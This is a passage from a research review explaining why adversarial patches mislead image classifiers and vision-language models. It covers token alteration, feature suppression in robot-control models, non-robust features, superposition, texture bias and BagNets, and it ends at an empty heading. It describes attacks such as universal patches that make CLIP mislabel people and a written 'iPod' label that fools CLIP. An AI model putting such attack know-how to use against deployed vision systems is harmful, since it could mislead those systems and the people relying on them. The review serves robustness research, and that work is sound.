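Vision-language models often use a transformer to process the image. *InfraPatch* notes that robustness tests of these models typically perturb the whole image, so there are few results for local patches. In *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026), one universal patch on infrared images made CLIP label people as zebras, giraffes or a frisbee, with more than 80% confidence in several examples. The same patch lowered LLaVA-1.6's image-captioning score from 68.0 to 52.8, while three rival patterns lowered it by between 4 and 7 points. These tests show that a local patch can mislead such models, but not whether it does so through attention.

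Altering the tokens themselves gives a better idea of where the damage enters. In *STRAP-ViT*, Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues (2026) look for image tokens whose numbers have an unusual distribution and alter two to eight of them before the first attention layer. They report that this brings accuracy on patched images to within 2 to 3 percentage points of clean accuracy for ViT-B and DINOv2, and that altering the tokens covering half of the patch is enough. The remaining tokens must therefore contain enough evidence for the right answer, as *PatchCleanser* also showed for other networks by masking images. But altering a token changes both its key and its value, so the recovery can't separate the effect of the attention weight a patch attracts from the effect of the information it supplies.

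### Suppressing a feature linked to the patch

An intervention deeper in the network could identify the mechanism more precisely. *Detect and Suppress* (Horiba, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two robot-control models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The study used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal vectors into a few recurring features, and found one feature whose activity tracked the presence of a patch. When a separate detector flagged a patch, the program subtracted part of that feature.

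With the larger model, π0.5, the robot completed 54.4% of its tasks when no patch appeared. When the patch appeared ten times during a task, completion fell to 26.0%, and suppression raised it to 32.4%. When the patch appeared three times, suppression raised completion from 46.8% to 49.2%, which is 12 more successes in 500 trials and could be chance. Suppression should work at least as well with a perfect detector as with a real one, but with a perfect detector it raised completion to only 29.2% in the test with ten appearances, so differences of a few points mean little here.

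The evidence that the patch works through this feature is weak. Horiba and colleagues chose the feature because it correlated with the patch, and suppressing some randomly chosen features also helped, although less. The model also makes errors without an optimised pattern. A plain picture of a robot gripper, inserted ten times, reduced completion to 4.4%, far below the 26.0% for the optimised patch. Suppression worked much better against the gripper picture, raising completion to 33.6%.

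The experiment has little direct bearing on classification. It includes no classifier, and a robot's errors can build up because each wrong movement changes the scene it faces next. The robot can also recover when no patch is visible, whereas a classifier has to answer from a single image. The condition closest to classification keeps the patch visible throughout the task, and there suppression lowered π0.5's completion rate from 12.4% to 9.0%.

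## What does an effective patch contain?

Pooling and attention explain how a strong local signal can override the rest of an image, but not why such a small pattern produces so strong a signal. The finished patches offer some clues.

### Fur, eyes and miniature targets

Karmon and colleagues show two universal patches for each of their 14 target classes, one with valid pixel values and one with unrestricted values. Many of the patches, especially those with valid values, contain fur, eyes, a beak or the rough shape of the target.

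For the patches with valid pixel values, Karmon and colleagues list the average score of each target on 40 classes of source images. A selection shows how much the targets differed, where 1 is the maximum:

| Source image | Baseball | Tree frog | iPod | Monitor | Volcano |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hummingbird | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Banana | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
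| Wing | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| Brown bear | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Hatchet | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Academic gown | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Averaged over all 40 source classes, patches targeting baseball score 0.93, compared with 0.16 for monitor and 0.11 for volcano. The source class also matters, since almost no patch worked on hatchets or academic gowns. But if the 40 classes account for all 100 test images, each source class's result is based on only two or three images on average.

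Karmon and colleagues suggest that locally structured classes such as baseball suit a small patch better than globally structured ones such as volcano. A few stitches on white leather are distinctive, whereas a piece of mountainside could belong to many scenes. The high scores for tree frog fit this idea. The low scores for monitor also fit if a network needs the whole frame to tell a screen from other flat surfaces. But they offer the idea only as a guess, and they had one such patch per class and no independent measure of how local a class's structure is. The object's size could matter instead, because a whole baseball fits into a small patch more naturally than a volcano does.

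A small patch can also make the network classify an image as a volcano. With unrestricted pixel values, the volcano patch worked at nearly every position on a photograph of a gondola. In *TnT Attacks! Universal Naturalistic Adversarial Patches Against Deep Neural Network Systems*, Doan, Xue and colleagues later optimised patches of the same size for the same 14 targets and the same network. These patches reached the target in 98.1% of cases on average. Even if every failure had involved the volcano patch, it would still have succeeded on about 73% of the images. Much of the difference between baseball and volcano therefore seems to come from how hard it is to find a good pattern, and less from what a small area can contain.

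An effective patch may show a recognisable eye or some fur, but it must also contain something that an ordinary picture of the same thing lacks or has only in a much weaker form. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) shrank ordinary photographs of target classes and used them as patches against ResNet-50. The target class received an average probability of 0.0024, or 0.0018 when the patches were pieces cut from the middle of such photographs. Without any patch, a class picked at random from 1,000 gets 0.001 on average. The photographs barely helped, much like the toaster photograph that Brown and colleagues used as a control.

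### A pattern that dominates the image

*Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020) describes this strength in terms of features. It claims that a universal perturbation contains dominant features of its own, and that the image behaves like noise added to them. This reverses the usual description, in which the perturbation is the noise.

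To test the claim, they gave a network three inputs separately: the image a, the perturbation b, and their sum c. Each input produces a list of 1,000 logits, which we can call L_a, L_b and L_c. They then measured how closely the logits of the sum follow those of each part, using the Pearson correlation:

r(L_b, L_c) = covariance of L_b and L_c / (standard deviation of L_b × standard deviation of L_c)

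The correlation is 1 if the two lists rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they have no linear relation. When r(L_b, L_c) is much higher than r(L_a, L_c), the perturbation accounts for more of the network's response than the image does.

Zhang and colleagues first tested the measure on 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs, adding the two pictures in each pair together. VGG19 gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs in 445 pairs. In 96% of these, the label was that of the photograph with the higher correlation. In the other 555 pairs, the network gave a label that matched neither photograph, and the two correlations were closer together.

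Adding moderate random noise to a photograph left its logits almost intact, with a correlation of 0.91 between the clean and noisy versions. When a universal perturbation with the target class "sea lion" was added instead, the logits of the combined image followed those of the perturbation. Their correlation with the clean image's logits was close to zero, although no pixel value had changed by more than 10 steps out of 255. A universal perturbation without a fixed target also dominated the photograph, but less clearly.

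Perturbations made for a single image had the opposite effect: the logits still followed the image more than the perturbation, even though the network gave the wrong label. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such a perturbation forms features only in combination with its image. This would also fit the failure of Karmon and colleagues' single-image patches on other images. A universal pattern has to contain features of its own because it cannot rely on the surrounding image.

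The main results for perturbations come from one photograph, but a second experiment gives them broader support. If images are only background noise to a universal perturbation, the choice of images used in the optimisation shouldn't matter much. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced the ImageNet photographs with pictures from three other collections, one of which consists of scenes such as rooms and landscapes. On GoogLeNet, the resulting perturbations reached their target on 58.9% to 60.0% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 59.9% for those optimised on ImageNet. White images and random noise worked less well, so the images act as noise only in a loose sense. They provide varied visual content, which plain noise lacks, for the perturbation to overcome.

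The dominant features are also largely specific to one network. *Universal adversarial perturbations* reports that such perturbations generalise well across networks, and those of Zhang and colleagues did cause errors on networks they were not optimised for. But those networks rarely predicted the target class, "sea lion". VGG16 predicted it for 44.5% of images when the perturbation had been optimised for the closely related VGG19, and the rate was 13.7% in the other direction. For every other pair of networks, the rate was below 2%.

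Zhang and colleagues didn't test patches, and their method would need adapting because a patch replaces pixels instead of being added to them. A similar test could compare the classifier's logits for the patch on a blank background with its logits for the patched photograph. A high correlation would describe the patch's dominance but wouldn't explain where such dominant features come from.

### Useful patterns that people overlook

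One explanation is that the networks learned these features from ordinary photographs, because they help to predict the right label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any rule f that turns an image x into a number. For simplicity, they assume two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1, and they scale each feature so that its average is 0 and its variance 1. A feature is useful if

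E[y × f(x)] > 0

where E stands for the average over images. In other words, the feature tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even after an adversary changes each image in the most damaging way allowed:

E[smallest value of y × f(x + δ), over all permitted δ] > 0

A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust. Suppose some fine pattern in fur averages +0.4 for dogs and −0.4 for cats. Its usefulness is 0.4, so it helps a classifier tell them apart. If a permitted perturbation can shift the feature by 0.6 in either direction, it can lower the dog average to −0.2 and raise the cat average to +0.2, so that the pattern indicates the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards any pattern that improves predictions, whether or not it is robust.

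Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real pictures contain useful non-robust features by building a training set that looks entirely mislabelled. They took a picture of a dog, for example, added a faint perturbation that made a trained network classify it as a cat, and changed its label to "cat". After doing this for the whole training set, they trained a new network only on the altered pictures and tested it on ordinary pictures with their correct labels.

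In one version, they chose the new label at random. In another, they always replaced a class with the same other class, so that every dog became a cat, for instance. The accuracy of the new networks on ordinary test pictures was:

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
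| Perturbed pictures, fixed change of labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. To a person, none of the training pictures labeled "cat" showed a cat, yet the network learned to classify many real cats correctly, so the information must have come from the perturbations.

The version with fixed changes has the lowest accuracy but gives the strongest evidence. With random labels, a perturbation might carry a little of the target's visible appearance, and Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge a check by Gabriel Goh that found such traces can account for a small part of the accuracy. With fixed changes, the network learns from the visible content to label a dog as a "cat", which makes it wrong on ordinary dogs, yet it still scored 43.7%.

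*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), which discusses the philosophical consequences, concludes that the features are not just quirks of one training set. People may miss them because their eyesight isn't sharp enough, or because they cannot take in fine patterns that span a whole picture. However, people can guess the network's label for some adversarial images.

Ilyas and colleagues also predicted that adversarial examples would transfer more often between networks that learn similar features. They trained five architectures on relabelled pictures made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by ResNet-50's adversarial examples. But non-robust features need not explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues mention that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that exploit no such features, and that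 a new network trained on them cannot learn to classify ordinary pictures.

### More features than dimensions

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, explain the same relabelling result differently. Superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The vector h in such a layer is roughly

h = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a_k f_k + b

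where each f is a direction that stands for one feature, each a is the strength of that feature in the current image, and b is a constant. In a space of n dimensions, at most n directions can all be at right angles to each other. If k is larger than n, some directions must overlap, and activating feature i then also seems to activate feature j, by a_i × (f_i · f_j).

Overlap between feature directions is usually harmless because most features are absent from most images. Suppose that 50 features each have an overlap of 0.1 with the direction for "toaster". An ordinary image may contain three of them at full strength, producing a false toaster signal of 0.3. The network can learn to subtract 0.3 and set anything negative to zero. An adversary who raises all 50 features by only 0.2 produces a false signal of 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1, and 0.7 of it remains after the subtraction. This resembles the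 accumulation of many small changes that Goodfellow and colleagues described, except that here the changes add up inside the network and can do so again at each layer.

Gorton and Lewis tested this on toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. They controlled the amount of superposition by varying how often the features occur. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to small perturbations, apart from a dip where features arranged themselves in opposite pairs. Training the networks on adversarial examples reduced superposition. Networks without this training had about twice as much overlap between features.

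The evidence from a real classifier is less direct because nobody can yet adjust the superposition in ResNet-18. Gorton and Lewis instead compared versions with different amounts of adversarial training. The sparse autoencoders they trained on each version reconstructed the internal vectors of robust networks more accurately, which they take as a sign of less superposition. In an ordinary ResNet-18, a strong adversarial perturbation raised the average number of active features in the last layer from 126 to 351, as their account predicts. However, a simpler one-step perturbation raised it only to 128.

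The better reconstruction does not clearly favour superposition over non-robust features, because both explanations predict much the same result. In the account by Ilyas and colleagues, adversarial training prevents the network from using brittle features. A network that uses fewer features should also be easier for an autoencoder to reconstruct. Gorton and Lewis could vary superposition directly in toy networks, but those networks are far simpler than an image classifier.

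The accounts differ more sharply about what the perturbation contains. According to Ilyas and colleagues, a perturbation that makes a network classify a dog as a cat contains faint patterns that correlate with cats in photographs. According to Gorton and Lewis, it activates many features that may be unrelated to cats but overlap with the features for cats inside the network. They argue that a new network can still learn from such a perturbation because the interfering combinations of features involve parts of the network that are useful on ordinary pictures. For this to work across architectures, different networks would need to have similar overlaps, which the ResNet-18 experiments don't test. The two mechanisms could occur together, and neither paper claims that its own is the only one.

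### From faint perturbations to visible patches

Both accounts mainly concern faint perturbations that cover the whole image, so they apply only partly to patches. The definition of a non-robust feature still applies, because it depends on which changes the adversary may make. If the adversary may change anything inside a small square, a feature is non-robust whenever such a square can reverse it, even if the feature is plainly visible. Fur and eyes, for example, are useful evidence for a jaguar or a tiger cat, but a patch can easily use them to produce those classes if the network responds to them wherever they appear.

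The relabelling experiment would be harder to repeat with patches. If every picture labelled "toaster" contained the same visible sticker, the new network could learn to recognise the sticker without learning anything about toasters. The result from Ilyas and colleagues therefore makes it plausible that patches exploit useful patterns, but does not show that they do.

Superposition may matter less for patches, or in a different way. Gorton and Lewis expect adversarial perturbations to look like noise because they activate many unrelated features, but the universal patches of Karmon and colleagues often look like the target. A patch's pixels can be changed by any amount, so it can activate the target's own features directly instead of relying on many small overlaps between features. But a photograph of the target should activate those features too, and Casper and colleagues found that photographs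 hardly work. Overlapping features could partly explain why optimised patches work better. One way to test this would be to compare how many features are activated by an optimised patch and by a photograph of its target.

Casper and colleagues also found that a universal patch can produce its target class beside another object even if the classifier does not assign that class to the patch alone. They made patches that ResNet-50 did not classify as the target when shown alone at full size. They printed the ten most effective of 100 such patches and photographed each beside nine ordinary objects, including a banana and a toaster. The target class received an average probability of 31%, with large differences between photographs. This complicates the idea that a universal patch simply contains the features of its target, though scale may explain part of the result. One patch with the target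 "pufferfish" clearly shows a crane, but its colours and markings also resemble a pufferfish. Casper and colleagues suspect that these become more prominent when the picture shrinks and the crane's finer details disappear.

### A traffic light beside a bee

When a patch has recognisable content, researchers can use real objects to test an explanation of why it works. Casper and colleagues used an image generator to make patches that are easier to describe than ordinary adversarial patterns. The patches that made ResNet-50 classify bees as flies often contained coloured circles, but these may have been irrelevant if a hidden fine pattern caused the error. To check, they pasted an ordinary picture of a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The network's classification changed from bee, with 55% confidence, to fly, with 97%.

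The traffic light had not been optimised, so the coloured circles themselves must matter, at least beside a bee. The effect also depends on the rest of the image. Patches that made the network classify traffic lights as flies looked different from those that made it classify bees as flies. Blue objects made the network classify Indian elephants as African ones, but when Casper and colleagues generated pictures to represent each elephant class by itself, the African ones were no bluer than the Indian ones. An effective patch can therefore contain whatever separates the target class from one particular rival, even if it isn't typical of the target in general.

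Changing the prediction from bee to fly was also much easier than changing it from banana to toaster. The classifier first gave the bee 55%, which left at most 45% for the fly, so the bee's logit may have been only 0.2 higher. With the traffic light added, the fly got 97%, so its logit was at least 3.5 above the bee's. The traffic light therefore shifted the difference between the logits by at least 3.7, compared with at least 8 for the toaster sticker beside the banana. Both figures are minimums, but bees and flies are similar classes, and a modest shift may be enough to change the prediction from one to the other. Casper and colleagues also tried up to ten natural objects for most of their other pairs of classes, and they display the six most strongly affected of 50 images. Their examples therefore show that ordinary objects can act as patches, but don't establish that they usually do.

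Some of the associations they found are reasonable, such as the barber's pole stripes in patches for "barbershop". Patches for "bikini", however, contain a particular type of skin, which may appear with bikinis in the training photographs but is poor evidence for one. Both are visible counterparts of the predictive patterns that Ilyas and colleagues describe. The labels alone don't give the network enough information to separate the patterns a person would accept from the rest.

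### Flowers that aren't just flowers

Doan and colleagues searched for patches among the outputs of an image generator trained on flowers. Participants in a 250-person survey rated the resulting patches as natural in 89.6% of votes, compared with 97.2% for real flower photographs. In a separate survey of the same size, patches made with Brown and colleagues' method scored 12% and those made with Karmon and colleagues' method scored 0.4%.

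These flowers covered between 10% and 20% of the image, and four examples produced their target class on 94% to 95% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. When one of them was tested in nine different positions, its success rate stayed between 91.8% and 96.5%. Random photographs of real flowers had a much smaller effect, so the patch does not work simply because it looks like a flower. On 1,000 images, the classifier made errors on 21.1% without a patch, 24.9% with a patch of random colour and 30.5% with a random flower, counting any wrong answer rather than only a target class.

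Three of the four targets in this test were custard apple, artichoke and pineapple, whose overlapping scales or bumps look a little like petals. The flowers may have worked partly through this resemblance. But resemblance doesn't obviously explain the results of a face-recognition test, in which flower patches made a network identify other people as Barack Obama in up to 97.3% of cases. The patches may contain fine patterns that people don't notice among the petals. Doan and colleagues didn't replace an effective flower with a similar real one, as Casper and colleagues did with the traffic light, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from what people see.

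A patch that looks natural has to be larger to work as well. When Doan and colleagues dropped the requirement that patches look like flowers, a patch covering about 5% of the image succeeded almost every time, whereas the flowers needed more than 10%. Natural-looking patterns can evidently be very effective, but the flower generator can't draw the most effective patterns for a given area.

### Written words

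For some networks, an effective patch can contain just a written word. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Gabriel Goh and colleagues attached a piece of paper with the word "iPod" to an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. They also found units in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name.

CLIP can use a written word as evidence for a label even though the word has neither the shape nor the surface of the object it names. It learned from pictures and their accompanying text, and a photograph of a product often shows the product's name. This evidence stops being useful when someone attaches the wrong word. Writing is therefore a non-robust feature if the permitted change is adding a small piece of paper, although anybody can read it. A patch doesn't need an optimised pattern to produce a strong local signal when training has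 already strongly linked a small, easily copied mark to a class.

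## Is a preference for texture the cause?

Texture, like written words, can fit into a small area. A small piece of fur, bark or brick is often enough to show what it belongs to, whereas the outline of a cat extends around the whole animal. If a network relies more on texture than on shape, a small patch could supply the kind of evidence that most affects its classification.

This explanation requires that networks rely more on texture than on shape, that a small area of texture can determine the classification, and that a network that relied more on shape would be harder to fool with a patch. Researchers have studied the preference for texture in great detail, but very few have tested whether changing it makes a network more resistant to patches.

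### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, measured the preference with cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. They define texture as a region with the same statistics throughout, so its parts look much alike, and shape as all the contours that describe an object's form, not only its silhouette.

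Geirhos and colleagues started with 160 photographs of objects on a white background and 48 pictures of textures, in 16 categories such as cat, elephant, bottle and clock. All four networks they tested classified these pictures correctly. They then combined the objects and textures by style transfer, which adjusts the pixels of a new picture until a network's features match the layout of one source and the surface statistics of the other. This produced 1,280 pictures, including a cat with the skin of an elephant.

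People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The networks classified the same pictures. ResNet-50 called the cat an Indian elephant with 64% confidence. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the shares were:

| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---:|---:|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
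| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The shape bias is the percentage of shape answers among those that matched either the shape or the texture, and a network with a shape bias below 50% has a texture bias. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) tested another ResNet-50 on these pictures in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*. The network gave the texture's category for 48.4% of the pictures and the shape's for 11.7%. About 40% of its answers matched neither, so its answers to many of the pictures reveal little about which cue it prefers.

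Geirhos and colleagues also repainted every ImageNet image in the style of a randomly chosen painting. In the resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, an object's texture no longer helps predict its class. A ResNet-50 trained only on these images had a shape bias of 81%, although its architecture was unchanged. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% for a ResNet-50 trained on the original ImageNet.

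The stylised network was also more robust to most image distortions, such as noise, though not to blur. Geirhos and colleagues attribute this to its shape bias. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) cautions that this link is only a hypothesis, because training on altered images can make a network more robust for other reasons.

### Texture everywhere, shape in one place

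Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, make three objections to the cue-conflict experiment:

- Style transfer copies more than texture. The pictures also contain colours and pieces of outline from the texture source, so a "texture" answer may be a response to these.
- The texture fills the whole picture, including the background, while the shape is confined to the object. A network that adds up local evidence therefore receives more evidence for the texture's class.
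- The icons that people clicked on showed silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

The icons would have to influence people's answers very strongly to explain a difference between 96% and 22%, especially since the instructions told people that there was no right or wrong answer. A more serious problem is that the texture covers the whole picture, particularly if the experiment is supposed to explain patches. Elephant skin across the whole picture can contribute to all 49 of ResNet-50's local logits for a class, whereas a small patch strongly affects only some. The cue-conflict experiment shows that a network may follow texture when there is a lot of it, but it doesn't show that a small amount of texture is enough to have this effect.

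A preference for texture also doesn't explain why the patch overrides the banana, which has a texture of its own. If the network only measured how much of each texture was present, the label would match whichever covered the larger area, usually the object. A patch that covers 5% of the image has to provide much stronger evidence per unit of area, and a general preference for texture doesn't explain why it would.

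### A product of training

The stylised network showed that convolutional networks can learn to prefer shape. Hermann and colleagues investigated why they usually don't. They trained networks to name either the shape or the texture in pictures where the two differed, including large letters made of small copies of another letter. With the letters, AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned shape at least as accurately as texture, so their architecture did not prevent them from using shape.

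One cause of the preference for texture is random cropping, a routine step in ImageNet training. To vary the pictures, the training program cuts out a random rectangle covering 8% to 100% of each photograph and resizes it to fill the input. A small rectangle may cut off most of a cat's outline but still contain plenty of fur. When Hermann and colleagues used centre crops instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

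Other changes to the training pictures had larger effects in combination. Random changes of colour, blur and noise raised the shape bias to 36.1% with hardly any loss of accuracy. Adding crops that always included at least 64% of the photograph raised it to 48.7%, and stronger changes with longer training raised it to 62.2%, with an accuracy of 71.1%. Replacing every convolution in a ResNet-50 with local self-attention left the shape bias almost unchanged, at 20.2% compared with 23.2%.

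A texture-biased network also doesn't discard all information about shape. Hermann and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the last feature map of an ordinary ResNet-50, using cue-conflict images. The classifier identified the texture in 80.9% of cases and the shape in 66.2%, where chance is 6.25%. Shape accuracy was lower after global average pooling. So the network may still represent the shape of a banana that it misclassifies, and lose part of this information just before the output.

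Random crops could make a network more vulnerable to patches more directly, because they train it to name an object from a small part of it. But a crop fills the whole input, so it doesn't compete with a larger object as a patch does, and Hermann and colleagues did not test how crops affect vulnerability to patches.

### Recognition from small tiles

BagNets, the small-receptive-field networks on which *PatchGuard* built its defence, show how much a network can achieve with local evidence alone. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced three versions, in which each local feature depends on a tile 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, respectively. Like ResNet-50, they average the local logits without using the tiles' positions.

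A BagNet cannot detect whether the parts of an object fit together. Brendel and Bethge point out that a picture of five loose wheels would give it more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle.

Even so, BagNets classify ImageNet photographs well. Geirhos and colleagues compared them with ResNet-50 on both ordinary and stylised pictures, training a separate network for each. The table gives top-5 accuracy, the share of pictures for which the right class is among the network's five highest scores:

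| Network | Tile as share of a 224-pixel image | Ordinary pictures | Stylised pictures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BagNet, 9-pixel tiles | 0.16% | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel tiles | 0.58% | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel tiles | 2.2% | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| ResNet-50 | n/a | 92.9% | 79.0% |

Brendel and Bethge give slightly higher figures for the two larger tiles, 80.5% and 87.6%. The result for 17-pixel tiles is about as good as AlexNet's.

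Geirhos and colleagues take the poor results on stylised pictures as evidence that these pictures contain little useful local texture. But the BagNet with 33-pixel tiles still reached 48.9% top-five accuracy on them, compared with 0.5% for guessing five classes at random. A tile of that size can contain an eye or the corner of an object, and style transfer preserves some of this structure, so local evidence includes more than texture.

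The tiles that Brendel and Bethge found most influential confirm this. They showed beaks for flamingos and lettering for book jackets. For the tench, a large fish, they showed fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. The evidence maps also highlighted animals' eyes and legs. None of these is a texture in the sense of a uniform surface.

A BagNet's accuracy shows that local evidence can be sufficient, but not that ordinary networks use it in the same way, so Brendel and Bethge compared the two directly. VGG16's logits had a correlation of 0.88 with those of the BagNet with 33-pixel tiles and 0.70 with those of the BagNet with 9-pixel tiles. They also scrambled photographs with a method that preserves the statistics of VGG's features but destroys the overall layout. VGG16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of these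 pictures hard to recognise. The test may make VGG16 look less dependent on layout than it is, because the method preserves exactly the statistics that VGG computes.

A third comparison tested whether distant parts of a picture affect each other's contribution to the output. Suppose hiding a wheel lowers the "bicycle" logit by 2 and hiding the saddle lowers it by 1. In a BagNet, hiding both lowers it by exactly 3 if no tile includes parts of both. In an ordinary network the result can differ, because features may respond to combinations of distant parts. Brendel and Bethge found few such interactions beyond about 30 pixels in VGG16, but more in deeper and more accurate networks such as ResNet-50, so VGG16 is more like a BagNet than those networks are.

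### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues used a simpler test than setting cues against each other. They weakened one cue in ordinary photographs and measured how much of its original accuracy a network kept. To disrupt global shape, they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the tiles. A 6 by 6 grid, with tiles about 37 pixels wide, was meant to disrupt local shape as well. They weakened texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but tends to preserve strong edges, and removed colour by converting pictures to greyscale.

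Twenty people took the same test. The set contained 800 pictures from 16 categories, and each person saw only one version of each picture, for 0.2 seconds. They answered by clicking on words instead of icons and could also choose "not clear". The results, as shares of the accuracy on unaltered pictures, were:

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture suppressed | Colour removed |
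|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP's vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The standard ResNet50 kept 80% of its accuracy with texture suppressed but only 28% with local shape disrupted. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. With modern training, including more varied pictures and a longer training time, the same architecture kept 62% in the local-shape test. EfficientNet kept only 24%, so newer training methods don't always help.

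The 80% and 28% figures are less comparable than they appear because the two treatments differ in strength. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, a similar bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. The shape measure also compares edges at matching positions, so moving an intact eye to another part of the picture counts as a loss of shape. We can't tell from these numbers what would happen if texture and local shape were weakened equally.

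Another reason for caution is that Burgert and colleagues mostly chose pictures that a ResNet50 had classified with the highest confidence. Such pictures probably contain more evidence than the network needs, so it can still classify them correctly when some texture is removed. On ImageNet with all 1,000 classes, the average share of accuracy kept was 62% with texture suppressed and 24% with local shape disrupted. The greater number of similar classes may explain part of the difference, but a 38% loss from suppressing texture is hard to reconcile with the claim that texture matters little. Local shape still mattered more than texture in 88% of the classes.

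The scoring rule also made the networks look worse, because it counted an answer as correct only if the network gave the right category a probability above 50%. When Burgert and colleagues instead took the category with the highest probability as the answer, the standard ResNet50 kept 36% of its accuracy with local shape disrupted, up from 28% but still far below the 76% for people.

*Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) treats a larger loss after shuffling as a sign that a network relies more on shape. Given the human result, that rule would mean ResNet50 relies on shape more than people do, the opposite of the cue-conflict result. More plausibly, people can use shape but don't depend on an intact arrangement, because they can also recognise an object from scattered parts. The suppression test measures both how much a person or network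 used what was removed and how well they can recognise the object from what remains.

### Tiles of 33 and 37 pixels

BagNets do well with tiles 33 pixels wide, but ResNet50 does badly when tiles 37 pixels wide are shuffled. If small tiles contain enough evidence to classify an image, shuffling slightly larger ones should do little harm.

Part of the answer is that the two results concern different networks. A BagNet has to learn from evidence that fits within its tiles. ResNet50 has a much larger receptive field, so its training can favour combinations of features that extend beyond 37 pixels, which shuffling destroys. The shuffled image may still contain the local evidence that a BagNet would use, but ResNet50 hasn't necessarily learned to rely on it alone.

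Shuffling also damages the evidence inside the small windows that a BagNet uses. A 33-pixel window fits inside a 37-pixel tile at only 5 of 37 horizontal positions and 5 of 37 vertical ones. Less than 2% of windows therefore contain an undisturbed piece of the original photograph, and the rest cross at least one border between unrelated pieces. With the 3-by-3 grid, whose tiles are about 75 pixels wide, a third of the windows remain undisturbed. Neither Brendel and Bethge nor Burgert and colleagues report how a BagNet performs on these shuffled pictures, but it might well do badly too.

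These borders also create false edges. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues copied narrow strips along the borders of a shuffled picture onto the unshuffled original. The shares of accuracy kept were:

| | 56-pixel tiles, borders only | 56-pixel tiles, shuffled | 28-pixel tiles, borders only | 28-pixel tiles, shuffled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet50, standard training | 80.9% | 54.8% | 54.0% | 6.9% |
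| ResNet50, modern training | 87.0% | 83.7% | 55.4% | 34.4% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95.7% | 85.9% | 91.1% | 34.7% |

For the standard ResNet50, the borders alone caused between two fifths and half of the loss. With 56-pixel tiles, they caused most of the loss for the ResNet50 with modern training. Burgert and colleagues are right that false edges don't explain all of the loss, but they explain a large share of it. This control didn't cover the 37-pixel tiles of the main experiment, and its copied strips also interrupt some real contours.

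Texture does seem to survive shuffling. *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation* (2021) reports that vision transformers had a texture bias 4.9 to 31.1 percentage points higher when they learned only from images in which such transformations had largely destroyed the overall structure.

Whether ResNet-50 relies on texture or on local shape makes little difference to a patch attack. A patch covering 2% or 3% of the picture can contain an eye or a beak as well as fur, and the universal patches of Karmon and colleagues contained all of these. If Burgert and colleagues are right, the explanation has to change from a preference for texture to a reliance on local evidence, but the network is still vulnerable to a strong local pattern.

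### Outlines without texture

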